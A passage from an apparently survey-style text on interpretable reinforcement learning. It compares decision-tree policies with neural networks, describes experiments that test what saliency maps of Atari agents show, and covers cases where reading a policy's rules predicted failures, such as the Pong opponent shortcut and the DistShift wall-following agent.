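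Kohler and colleagues argue that this restriction makes the training so hard. All four cells look the same at the start of a decision, so a learning algorithm has to give "test x" a single value there, although its true value depends on the cell. That value is an average over the cells where the agent tends to be, and the average changes whenever any other part of the policy changes. Improving one estimate can thus make others wrong. Finding the best policy under such a restriction is NP-hard, even for someone who knows all the rules of the environment.

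Their experiments fit this explanation. Q-learning found the optimal one-test tree in only 3% of runs, but it found an optimal policy in 50% of runs when it could see the coordinates. They also tried a task in which the agent's actions don't affect the next state, which makes it equivalent to ordinary classification. The hidden coordinates cause no difficulty there, and the algorithms consistently found the best tree.

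In a larger experiment, Kohler and colleagues trained trees with at most two tests on any path, using a version of CartPole with a maximum score of 200. Across 20 seeds, the most common directly trained trees repeated one action or one test forever and scored about 10. The best directly trained trees scored 160 and 175, depending on the algorithm. A typical tree copied from a network scored 185, and the best scored 200. The copied trees were also very similar across seeds, often differing only in the threshold of the first test. Topin and colleagues had found little difference between training trees directly and copying them from a network. They did not explain how they limited tree depth, so Kohler and colleagues had to try several methods, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

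Direct training can work better when the program fixes the shape of the tree in advance and adjusts only the tests and actions. SYMPOL does this, with the stabilising measures described earlier. Marton and colleagues compare it with networks and with trees copied from them, up to eight tests deep:

| Task | Network | Copied tree | SYMPOL tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −75 | −80 |
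| MountainCarContinuous | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −150 | −57 |

SYMPOL matched or nearly matched the network on three of the five tasks, and its trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 292 for the copies. In LunarLander, neither tree came close to landing reliably, but Ringer and Tokic's copied tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, did. They also pruned a copy for the continuous version to 32 leaves, with a return of 206. These results come from different teachers and partly from different versions of the task, so they do not show which approach is better. Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on copying or on trees of fixed shape. The most dependable way to get a readable policy that acts may be to train a network, copy it into a tree, and discard the network.

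## Testing what saliency maps appear to show

Copying a network into a tree works best when the state consists of a few meaningful numbers. Many agents see only pixels, so researchers often keep the network and display a saliency map instead. Saulières counts 32 works that explain agents with such maps, and most of their experiments used Atari games.

### How blurring produces a map

The method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* blurs a small region of the screen, measures how much the network's output changes, and colours the region accordingly. Let $I_t$ be the current frame, an 80 × 80 greyscale image, and $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of it. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a soft spot centred on the pixel at $(i,j)$, with values that fall from about 1 at the centre towards 0 further away. The altered frame is

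$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. It shows the blurred copy around $(i,j)$ and the original frame elsewhere. If the ball is at that spot, the blur spreads it out and the network has less precise information about its position.

The network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Let $\pi_u(I_{1:t})$ be the list of logits after frames 1 to $t$, and let $I'_{1:t}$ be the same frames with only the last one altered. The saliency of the spot is

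$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2,$$

which is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. The program repeats this for every fifth pixel across and down, so it needs 256 altered copies of each frame. It then enlarges the results to the size of the screen and adds them in blue. A red map shows the equivalent changes in the network's estimate of future reward.

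A bright region does not always affect the choice of action. Suppose the logits for "left", "stay" and "right" are 1.0, 0.9 and 0. Blurring one region raises all three by 2. That region's saliency is 6, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the logits. Blurring a different region instead changes the logits to 0.9, 1.0 and 0. That region's saliency is only 0.01, although "stay" has replaced "left" as the most probable action.

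Gradient maps, also called Jacobian maps, use calculus to find how strongly the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Object maps are made by painting over a whole object, such as an enemy, and measuring how much the network's estimates of each action's value change. Attention maps show the weights that some networks compute to select parts of the image.

### From a bright region to a strategy

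The Pong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. From this, the researchers concluded instead that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited the game's predictability, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

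The paper also reports a test of the maps on a problem with a known answer. The researchers trained agents to predict an expert's move and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed that move. Control agents saw random values there. All the agents played at or above human level, and nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games, and in a small survey they helped students see it. This is good evidence that the method can find a region that matters. The conclusion about Pong goes further, because the researchers inferred a strategy from a region.

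Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test such inferences. In a set of 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 (87%) they offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the 46 (7%) were supported by further experimental evidence. Eight of the claims, including those about the Pong shot, came from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, and none of these eight had such support.

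The three exceptions show that a test can be simple. Researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating it. A Space Invaders agent seemed to have a fixed habit of shooting from the left. When the researchers turned the enemy formation round, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. In the submarine game Seaquest, generated images suggested that an agent had not learned to surface when low on oxygen, and repeated runs confirmed that it usually died of suffocation.

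### Writing a claim that can fail

Some of the 46 claims would be hard to test at all. One paper stated that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that this was false. They recommend a template with three parts:

*{concept} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.*

The concept is something a person recognises on the screen, the representation is what the network is supposed to have learned about it, and the behaviour is what the agent should do as a result. The claim about the diver could become "divers are salient, so the agent has learned to treat divers and enemies alike and should shoot at both equally often." A researcher could check this by placing divers and enemies at the same positions and counting the shots at each.

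Testing a claim means changing something, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | change | change | same | reflecting the scene |
| Fat-hand | change | change | change | teleporting the player |

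The term "fat-hand" comes from causal research, where it describes an intervention that alters more than the experimenter intended. Most saliency methods rely on distorting the image, for example by blurring the ball. A blurred ball never occurs in the game, so the network's response to one may reveal little about how it handles real game situations. Atrey and colleagues therefore prefer semantics-preserving interventions. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the underlying state, such as the position of a brick, and then draws the screen as usual.

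### Three claims put to the test

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and saliency maps are often bright at the tunnel. This suggests that the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aims the ball at it. If so, the tunnel should remain bright wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues moved the brick pattern sideways and found that the tunnel was less salient when moved left and more salient when moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. They then reflected the bricks alone, and then the whole scene. The original saliency pattern did not return in any of these cases.

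The bright area therefore depended on where the tunnel was. This refutes the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels, but the agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in the place where it usually digs one. Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency here, so the experiment does not show where the agent sent the ball.

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Since the game is deterministic, the score could tell the agent how far along a memorised route it had got. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways:

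- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals;
- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and making it count down.

They repeated each alteration 50 times and followed the first 1,000 time steps. Reward changed under all four alterations, usually because the agent died early, yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its original values. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The p-values in the appendix imply that only the correlation for the fixed score was insignificant, although the text calls all but one of the correlations insignificant. Even the significant correlations are too weak to support the maps, because at 0.27 one quantity accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other. Some of that shared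 variation may come from the procedure, which set saliency to zero after the agent's death, when its reward had also stopped growing.

The saliency maps in this experiment were partly right, although the experiment is often read as a simple failure of saliency. The maps indicated that the network was sensitive to the score, and altering the score did change how well the agent played. But they could not show how the agent used the score or which alterations would make it play worse. Kohler and colleagues likewise criticise heatmaps in general for showing that an input is important without showing why.

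The last claim was that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. It was based on enemies seeming brighter when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency in the object maps. When they moved salient enemies closer and further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. They also report no correlation for the blur-based maps, which is slightly too strong. In those maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. After the enemies were moved, only one still showed a detectable effect, and it was small (−0.13). A person watching the game could have noticed this weak tendency and mistaken it for a consistent pattern.

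Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. The maps had suggested all three claims, but none proved to be a sound explanation of these agents. Maps can still be useful for suggesting claims. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, maps of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent showed little response to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

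The study covered only two games and one training algorithm, A2C. Its networks were feed-forward, so they had no memory of earlier steps beyond the frames in their input. The Pong agent had a memory and learned with a different algorithm, so the experiments did not retest the claims about it. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary, because they wanted to demonstrate a way of testing explanations. They also warn that repeated interventions would work less well on agents with a memory, which could carry the effects of one change into the next.

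### Randomisation checks

Randomisation checks, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, test the saliency method itself, whereas an intervention on the game tests a claim about one agent. A program replaces the weights of the network's output layer with random numbers, redraws the map and compares it with the original. It then repeats this for each layer below until the whole network is random. If the map still hardly changes, it cannot be a faithful picture of what the network learned. It may only be tracing edges and bright shapes on the screen.

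In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the check to five methods, using 1,000 states from each of four games. Maps from the blur-based method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* depended little on the output layer, although that layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. Blacking out regions instead of blurring them made almost no difference. The maps depended much more on the output layer when the method measured the change for only the chosen action instead of for all actions. Huber and colleagues think the original formula mostly detects general changes across the output layer, like the region in the earlier example that raised all three logits together.

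A method can fail this check for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. LIME divides the image into patches and gives each patch a single value. Its maps remained similar after randomisation on one of three measures, which Huber and colleagues attribute to the edges of the patches, since these stay in the same places whatever the network has learned. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits a common similarity measure because of evidence that features of the input survive randomisation and keep the score high. Some recent results are hard to attribute to such effects. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image classifier left maps from the SplitLRP method almost identical, with similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00.

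Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. To find out whether the bright pixels mattered to the agent, Huber and colleagues used an insertion test. It starts with a screen full of black or random noise and restores 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the most salient. After each step, it measures how much better than average the network rates its original action. With a good map, this value should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man:

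| Source of the map | Restoring from black | Restoring from noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur-based method | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action, did best on black screens and worse than a random map on noisy ones when it made its maps by blacking out regions. When Huber and colleagues had SARFA blur regions instead, its score on noisy screens rose to 1.12, but its score on black screens fell to about that of a random map. A saliency map therefore shows how sensitive a network is to one kind of damage, and another kind may produce a different map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, likewise warns that such tests depend on how the researcher replaces pixels and how large the replaced areas are.

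Huber and colleagues also noticed that SARFA never highlighted the displayed score in the maps they looked at, while the other methods regularly did. The score helps a network estimate how well the game is going, but that estimate need not affect its next move. A highlighted score might therefore have no influence on the agent's actions, though in Amidar the interventions showed that the score did influence them.

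### Maps that predict what will hurt an agent

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) give the most substantial recent defence of saliency for policies, but they accept much of this criticism and agree that maps alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average it over 50 screens, and track each object's share during training, rather than interpreting individual pictures. The screens stay the same throughout, so any change in the shares must come from the network's weights. This answers the worry that the maps only trace edges, at least where the shares change.

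Beylier and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Some methods in this family have done badly in randomisation checks, so the researchers repeated their key results with other saliency methods, including the blur-based one.

Researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the saliency for DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for A2C and PPO. When the bricks changed colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. With the original colours, QR-DQN scored about the same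 as A2C and PPO, so its weakness could not be detected from return alone.

This result is more convincing than an explanation invented after looking at a map, because the agents could have responded differently. But the four algorithms differ in many ways, so something other than their sensitivity to bricks could have caused the difference in robustness. Beylier and colleagues partly addressed this by changing how much past experience DQN stores and reuses. With less stored experience, the bricks' share fell from about 60% to about 25%, and the agents coped better with new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

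They also built a version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned rewards only for hitting the first ball, and others for hitting either. When given a choice between the balls in 100 trials per agent, agents mostly went for the one that had been more salient. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this pattern. Agents that earned no reward for the second ball still responded to it in the maps, and they sometimes played it too.

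The evidence from a simulated arm is weaker. The arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display, and the maps suggested that the agents relied more on the arm's sensed position than on vision. The maps showed significantly more saliency on the buttons for agents trained with moving buttons, which fits the idea that agents trained with fixed buttons had memorised the positions. But the agents trained with moving buttons also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4, and this gap in skill might also explain the difference in saliency. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained on fixed ones and see whether it reached for the old positions.

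The saliency methods agreed on most broad patterns but not on the exact shares of saliency. In the Pong experiments, the three alternative methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background. They also gave the displayed score more saliency, possibly because saliency spilled over from a nearby paddle. Researchers have to choose the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to capture relations such as distance and speed. The claim about nearby enemies in Amidar was about such a relation.

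### From games to robots

Researchers are now applying similar methods to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur many random combinations of image regions and record how far the robot's intended action changes each time. The score of region $r$ is

$$S_r = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - m_{k,r})\,\lVert \hat{a}_k - a^* \rVert^2.$$

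Here $a^*$ is the original action, $\hat{a}_k$ is the action in trial $k$ of $N$, $m_{k,r}$ is 0 if that trial blurs region $r$ and 1 otherwise, and $p$ is the probability of leaving a region clear. The score is roughly the average change in action over the trials that blur region $r$.

Zhang and colleagues then calculate the share of the most important regions that lie on things that should not matter, such as wall colours and reflections. If 30 of the 100 most important regions are on the wall, the ratio is 0.3. They report that this ratio predicts how well a policy performs in new conditions, which would make it useful for detecting shortcuts. The result depends on someone correctly deciding beforehand what is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues describe the blurring as a causal intervention, but in Atrey and colleagues' terms it is still a distortion, because nothing in the robot's surroundings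 changes. The method also measures single actions, so it does not show whether the robot would fail the task.

Hiding part of an image can disturb a policy even when that part is unimportant. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026), which studies agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, corrects for this by subtracting the average effect of random masks. If hiding a highlighted doorway changed the measure by 0.8 and hiding random areas changed it by 0.5 on average, the doorway's corrected effect would be 0.3.

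*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) removes the inputs that a saliency method ranks highest, runs the robot again from the same starting point, and records whether it still completes the task. Rankings based on complete runs identified important inputs better than rankings based on the immediate change in action. The study also kept only the highest-ranked inputs and removed the rest. Success remained low for every method, so even the best rankings did not identify a small set of inputs that was enough to complete the task.

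## Predicting how a policy will fail from its displayed rules

A viewer of a saliency map has to guess what rule connects a bright region with an action. A decision tree or a short program shows the rule, so a reader can work out what the policy would do in a situation that never came up in training. Someone else can then create that situation and check the prediction.

Predicting a policy's failure from its displayed rules is a real test only if the prediction is specific and made before the failure is observed. Reinforcement learning agents often do badly after even minor changes to their environment, as Marton and colleagues note, so predicting a lower score is usually safe. Predicting that the agent will walk past the goal and get stuck at the lava is a better test because it could easily be wrong. In a few published cases, people read a policy's rules and then confirmed a specific failure.

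### Pong with an opponent that stands still

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen move up and down to hit a ball back and forth. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents called SCoBots, which play from named quantities instead of pixels. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions and calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the VIPER algorithm then copies the network into a decision tree.

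They followed the tree's path for one Pong state and found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then noticed that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. When they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* gives the figure as 99.9%. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

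This suggests that an agent would miss the ball if the opponent stopped following it. Delfosse and colleagues used two modified versions of the game to test the idea. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In the other, it stands still after returning the ball. They report these results for agents trained on the ordinary game, and for SCoBots retrained without any information about the opponent:

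| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that sees pixels | 16.4 ± 1.5 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBots | 17.2 ± 1.9 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBots retrained without the opponent | 17.5 ± 1.8 | still able to play |

In the ordinary game, random play scores −20.7 and a human player 14.6, so the scores in the first column show no sign of a problem. The pixel network also failed, although its saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible reasons for its actions. The tree came from a different agent, so it could not prove anything about this network, but it revealed a regularity in the game that any agent might exploit.

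Hiding the opponent is the weaker of the two tests because it removes information the agent had always observed, and an agent might fail for that reason alone, whatever it used the information for. Keeping the opponent still leaves every object on the screen and removes only the link between the opponent and the ball.

The prediction is firmer for the retrained SCoBots. They receive no information about the opponent, so hiding it cannot change their actions. The opponent also plays as before when it is invisible, so the SCoBots' score must stay the same apart from chance.

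### Repairing a policy by editing its rules

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* repairs the same fault without retraining. Its method, INTERPRETER, prints the copied tree as a Python program in which each test uses either one feature or the difference between two. The Pong program scored 15.5 in the ordinary game and has six conditional tests, one of which uses the opponent's height. The program reaches that test when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half, unless the agent's paddle and the ball are at very different heights:

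*If the opponent's height is at most 0.25, choose "left"; otherwise, choose "right".*

In Pong, "left" moves the paddle down and "right" moves it up. The repair only replaces the opponent's height with the ball's height. Suppose the ball is at 0.6 and the opponent has stopped at 0.1. The original program chooses "left" and the repaired one chooses "right". In the ordinary game, the opponent would also be near 0.6, so both programs would choose "right". The repaired program performed as well as the original in the ordinary game, and its performance did not drop when the opponent stood still.

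The edit could keep the threshold of 0.25 because the two heights are nearly equal. A high correlation alone would not have been enough, because if one height were always twice the other, they would be perfectly correlated but the old threshold would be in the wrong place.

Only one of the six tests is flawed, but that test alone determines the action whenever the program reaches it. A summary of the program could easily have hidden the problem. The same paper ranks features by importance for small INTERPRETER programs, and its ranking for Pong highlights the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, which a sensible player would use. Readers had to look at the individual tests to find the one that involves the opponent.

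The repair is also evidence about what caused the failure. An agent could fail against a motionless opponent for other reasons, such as the ball arriving at unfamiliar angles, but then changing this variable would not have helped.

INTERPRETER's other edits address known problems. Seaquest gives points for shooting enemies but none for rescuing divers, so agents learn to leave the divers under water. The paper adds a line at the top of a 32-node program that sends the submarine up whenever a diver's horizontal position is above zero, apparently a sign that a diver is on board. The submarine then rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. A reader can also foresee that, while the new condition holds, the program will never reach the lines that shoot or steer in other directions. The rescue rate does not show how this affected the submarine's survival or score.

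In Tennis, no program with up to 64 nodes matched the original network. The agent plays from both sides of the net, so the researchers extracted a separate 32-node program for each side and added a test to choose between them. The combination did better than a single 64-node program. The idea for the split came from knowledge of the game and did not require finding a fault in the rules first.

### A goal that moved

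Marton and colleagues studied a grid world called DistShift, in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. The agent sees a three-by-three block of cells, and each test in its SYMPOL tree checks whether a certain object is in a certain cell. The tree averaged a reward of 0.939, close to the 0.951 of a neural network.

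Marton and colleagues read the tree and found that the agent had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty cell on its left, which makes it follow the wall. It had not learned to look for the goal or find a way around lava. They then moved the goal and the lava. In one layout, the agent followed the wall and got stuck at the lava. In another, it walked past the goal in the cell to its left and then got stuck at the lava. The second result fits their reading particularly well, because an agent that had learned to seek the goal could have reached it by turning and taking one step. They also report that policies people cannot read behave in the same way.

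They then retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions. The new tree has seven tests, and its rules apply in this order:

1. If the goal is to the left, turn left.
2. If the goal is to the right, turn right.
3. If there is a wall two cells ahead:
   - if the goal is diagonally ahead to the right, turn left if there is lava to the right, and otherwise move forward;
   - if the goal is directly ahead, move forward;
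   - in all other cases, turn left.
4. If there is no wall two cells ahead, turn right if there is lava directly ahead, and otherwise move forward.

The retrained agent reached the goal in the two layouts that Marton and colleagues illustrate, although they give no success rate. Its rules also let us predict a new failure. When there is a wall two cells ahead and the goal is diagonally ahead to the right, the tree tests for lava to the right but not directly ahead. If lava were directly ahead but not to the right, the agent would walk into it.

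The rules also limit how the agent searches. With no goal or lava nearby, it walks until a wall is two cells ahead and then turns left, so it circles the room with one free cell between itself and the wall. It checks for the goal only in the cells around it, so in a much larger room with the goal in the middle, it would keep circling and never find the goal. An engineer could check each prediction by drawing one new room. An average score over small rooms would not reveal this problem, and would reveal the first only if the random layouts included that arrangement.

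### Discovery or confirmation

These cases are weaker evidence that reading a policy's rules can predict its failures if the readers already knew what they would find. Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong fault "previously unknown" and describe how the path through the tree led them to examine the opponent. This is the strongest case, because they formed a suspicion from the tree and then ran an experiment that could have refuted it. But they report only the reading that succeeded, so their account doesn't show how often people suspect a test in the tree that turns out to be harmless.

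The INTERPRETER team knew about the Pong fault from this earlier work, which some of them had taken part in, so they knew which variable to look for. Their result is therefore evidence about how easy the repair is. DistShift's designers built it to test for this kind of failure, and Marton and colleagues chose it to demonstrate that reading a tree can reveal one. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton's doctoral thesis (2026), presents the case again without new tests, so it does not add a second confirmation.

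Marton and colleagues argue that, without a readable policy, people would need external methods or complex test cases to detect the fault. This seems too strong for DistShift, because moving the goal once is a simple test that exposes the fault in a neural network just as well. Reading the policy helps more when nobody has thought of the right test. Few people would have thought to freeze Pong's opponent before seeing the opponent in the tree.

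A blinded test would show whether readers can predict a policy's failures from its rules or only explain them afterwards. A tree with 50 nodes has many features that could look suspicious once a reader knows that the policy fails. In such a test, one team could train 20 policies with similar scores, ten of which rely on a shortcut. A second team, which does not know which ten, would read the rules and write down what each policy will do in several changed environments before anyone runs the policies in those environments. A third team could make the same predictions from scores and recordings of play, which would show how much the rules add.

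The results would have to include false alarms, because a reader who expected all 20 policies to fail would catch the ten faulty ones but be wrong about the ten sound ones. The hint-pixel experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* used planted faults in a similar way to test saliency maps. The Pong and DistShift cases have no comparable group of sound policies that people read without knowing whether they would fail.

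### From one action to a whole episode

Even a perfect reading gives only the action in each state. What happens next depends on the environment. With $\pi$ for the policy and $T$ for the transition probabilities, as before, the probability of a particular sequence of states from a starting state $s_0$ is

$$P(s_1,\dots,s_H \mid s_0) = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} T\big(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \pi(s_t)\big).$$

The displayed rules give the policy $\pi$, but the reader has to get the transition function $T$ from somewhere else. This is easy in DistShift because the layout is visible and each move has an obvious result, so a reader can trace the agent's whole route by hand.

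Pong is much harder to predict because the reader would need to know how the ball bounces and how the opponent moves. The version that Delfosse and colleagues used also has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. The probability that this never happens in ten steps is $0.75^{10}$, or about 5.6%, although some repeats make no difference because the new action is the same as the old one. A reader could predict that the agent will tend to move to the wrong height when the opponent stands still, but not how a particular rally will go or what the final score will be.

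Even people who write a simple formula can misjudge its effects over an episode. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues wanted an agent to pass between pairs of flags. They added a reward based on its horizontal distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. With the final version of the rewards, the agent scored −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player and −17,098 for random play. The formula set rewards rather than actions, but it was shorter than most decision trees, and they still did not foresee that the agent would stop.

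Some predictions need less knowledge of the environment. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the state omits the oxygen level in Seaquest, an agent cannot learn to base decisions on it. A reader can conclude this from the list of features without tracing any episodes.

An object can affect a policy's actions even if no test mentions it by name. In DistShift, for example, when the goal is in the cell on the agent's left, that cell is no longer empty. This changes the result of a test for an empty cell there, which can change the first tree's action.

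### Proofs over time

With a precise model of the environment, a mathematical proof can cover every possible episode. In the four-cell grid, for example, the policy moves right if x ≤ 1 and otherwise moves down, and the goal is the bottom-right cell. Let $d$ be the smallest number of moves from a cell to the goal.

| Cell | $d$ | Action | Next cell | New $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | right | top right | 1 |
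| Top right | 1 | down | goal | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | right | goal | 0 |
| Goal | 0 | down | goal | 0 |

Every action outside the goal reduces $d$ by one, so the agent reaches the goal within two moves from any starting cell. It then stays there, however long the episode lasts. The "Action" column comes from the tree, and the "Next cell" column comes from the layout. If the top-right cell contained an obstacle, the first row would be false and the proof would fail, even though the tree would be the same.

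Bastani and colleagues' proof that their repaired Pong tree never loses also covers whole games, so it has to combine the tree's tests with a mathematical model of how the ball and paddle move. Their Pong had only one paddle, so the guarantee does not extend to the Atari game, which has an opponent. It also would not cover a ball that bounced differently or a paddle that responded late. Within that model, though, such a proof is stronger evidence than any reading of the tree, and a solver, rather than a person reading the tree, found the fault that was repaired.

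A program can also predict the behaviour of policies that nobody can read. The model checker in Gross and colleagues' taxi experiment did this for neural networks. It had to run the networks and be given the rules of the simulated city, but nobody had to understand how the networks chose their actions.

### When a correct prediction is enough

If a program can predict a network's behaviour without anyone understanding the network, then a correct prediction does not prove understanding. A person can also predict behaviour correctly from a sign that does not cause it. In experiments by Beylier and colleagues, a large share of saliency on the bricks helped predict that a Breakout agent would cope badly with new colours, although it may not have been the cause.

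A reliable warning sign may be enough for someone who only has to decide whether to use an agent. But a sign that doesn't cause the behaviour is reliable only while the two stay correlated. The Pong agents used the opponent's height as a sign of the ball's height, which worked until the opponent stood still. People who predict an agent's behaviour from a correlated sign run the same risk.

An experiment with INTERPRETER shows that a program can reproduce a policy's choices perfectly and still leave its rule uncertain. The researchers used it to copy a human expert's policy for fertilising maize in a simulated field. The resulting program chose the same amounts as the expert's policy with 100% accuracy. The paper describes the expert's policy as applying fixed amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program instead tests differences such as nitrogen minus days since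 sowing, or nitrogen minus biomass.

If the expert follows only the calendar, a change in nitrogen would not affect its decisions but might well affect the program's. According to the paper, a crop specialist validated the features the program relies on, which makes the program more plausible but does not show which of the two rules the expert follows. Running both policies on the same dates with an unusual nitrogen level would help to answer that.

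Changes to the environment are most informative when rival explanations of a policy predict different actions. Holding the opponent still distinguishes "follow the ball" from "follow the other paddle", and moving the goal distinguishes "seek the goal" from "follow the wall". Correct predictions under such changes are good evidence that a reader has found the tests that matter, at least for the changes tried.

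Saliency measurements don't guarantee an explanation that an engineer can use. A large share of saliency on the bricks, for example, does not identify a rule to correct. In the Pong program, by contrast, the reader could find the line responsible for the failure, replace one variable, and predict what the new line would do.

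## Whether people understand a policy, and whether they can tell

The researchers who read the Pong program and the DistShift tree had worked on the methods. Their success does not show that other readers could do the same, or would notice if they misread the rules. User studies can test both, but are rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) in which only 16 of 74 papers included a user study.

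### Ability and feeling

Understanding a policy, in the sense used so far, means being able to predict and explain what it does. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a similar standard for scientific theories in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005). They hold that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations. Someone who notices that the MountainCar policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving would meet this standard, but someone who has to work through the policy's three formulas every time would not.

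Understanding is also a feeling that something makes sense. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct, because hindsight and overconfidence can also produce it.

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, also from 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because the attempt had exposed gaps in what they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that this happens partly because people mistake what they can see in a device for what they know about it. A printed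 decision tree has all its parts in view, so it may well encourage the same mistake, although these experiments did not involve policies.

### What the tests ask people to do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on self-reported ratings, which reveal people's opinions of an explanation but not whether it works. They recommend tests with answers that a researcher can check:

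| Test | What the person does | Main weakness |
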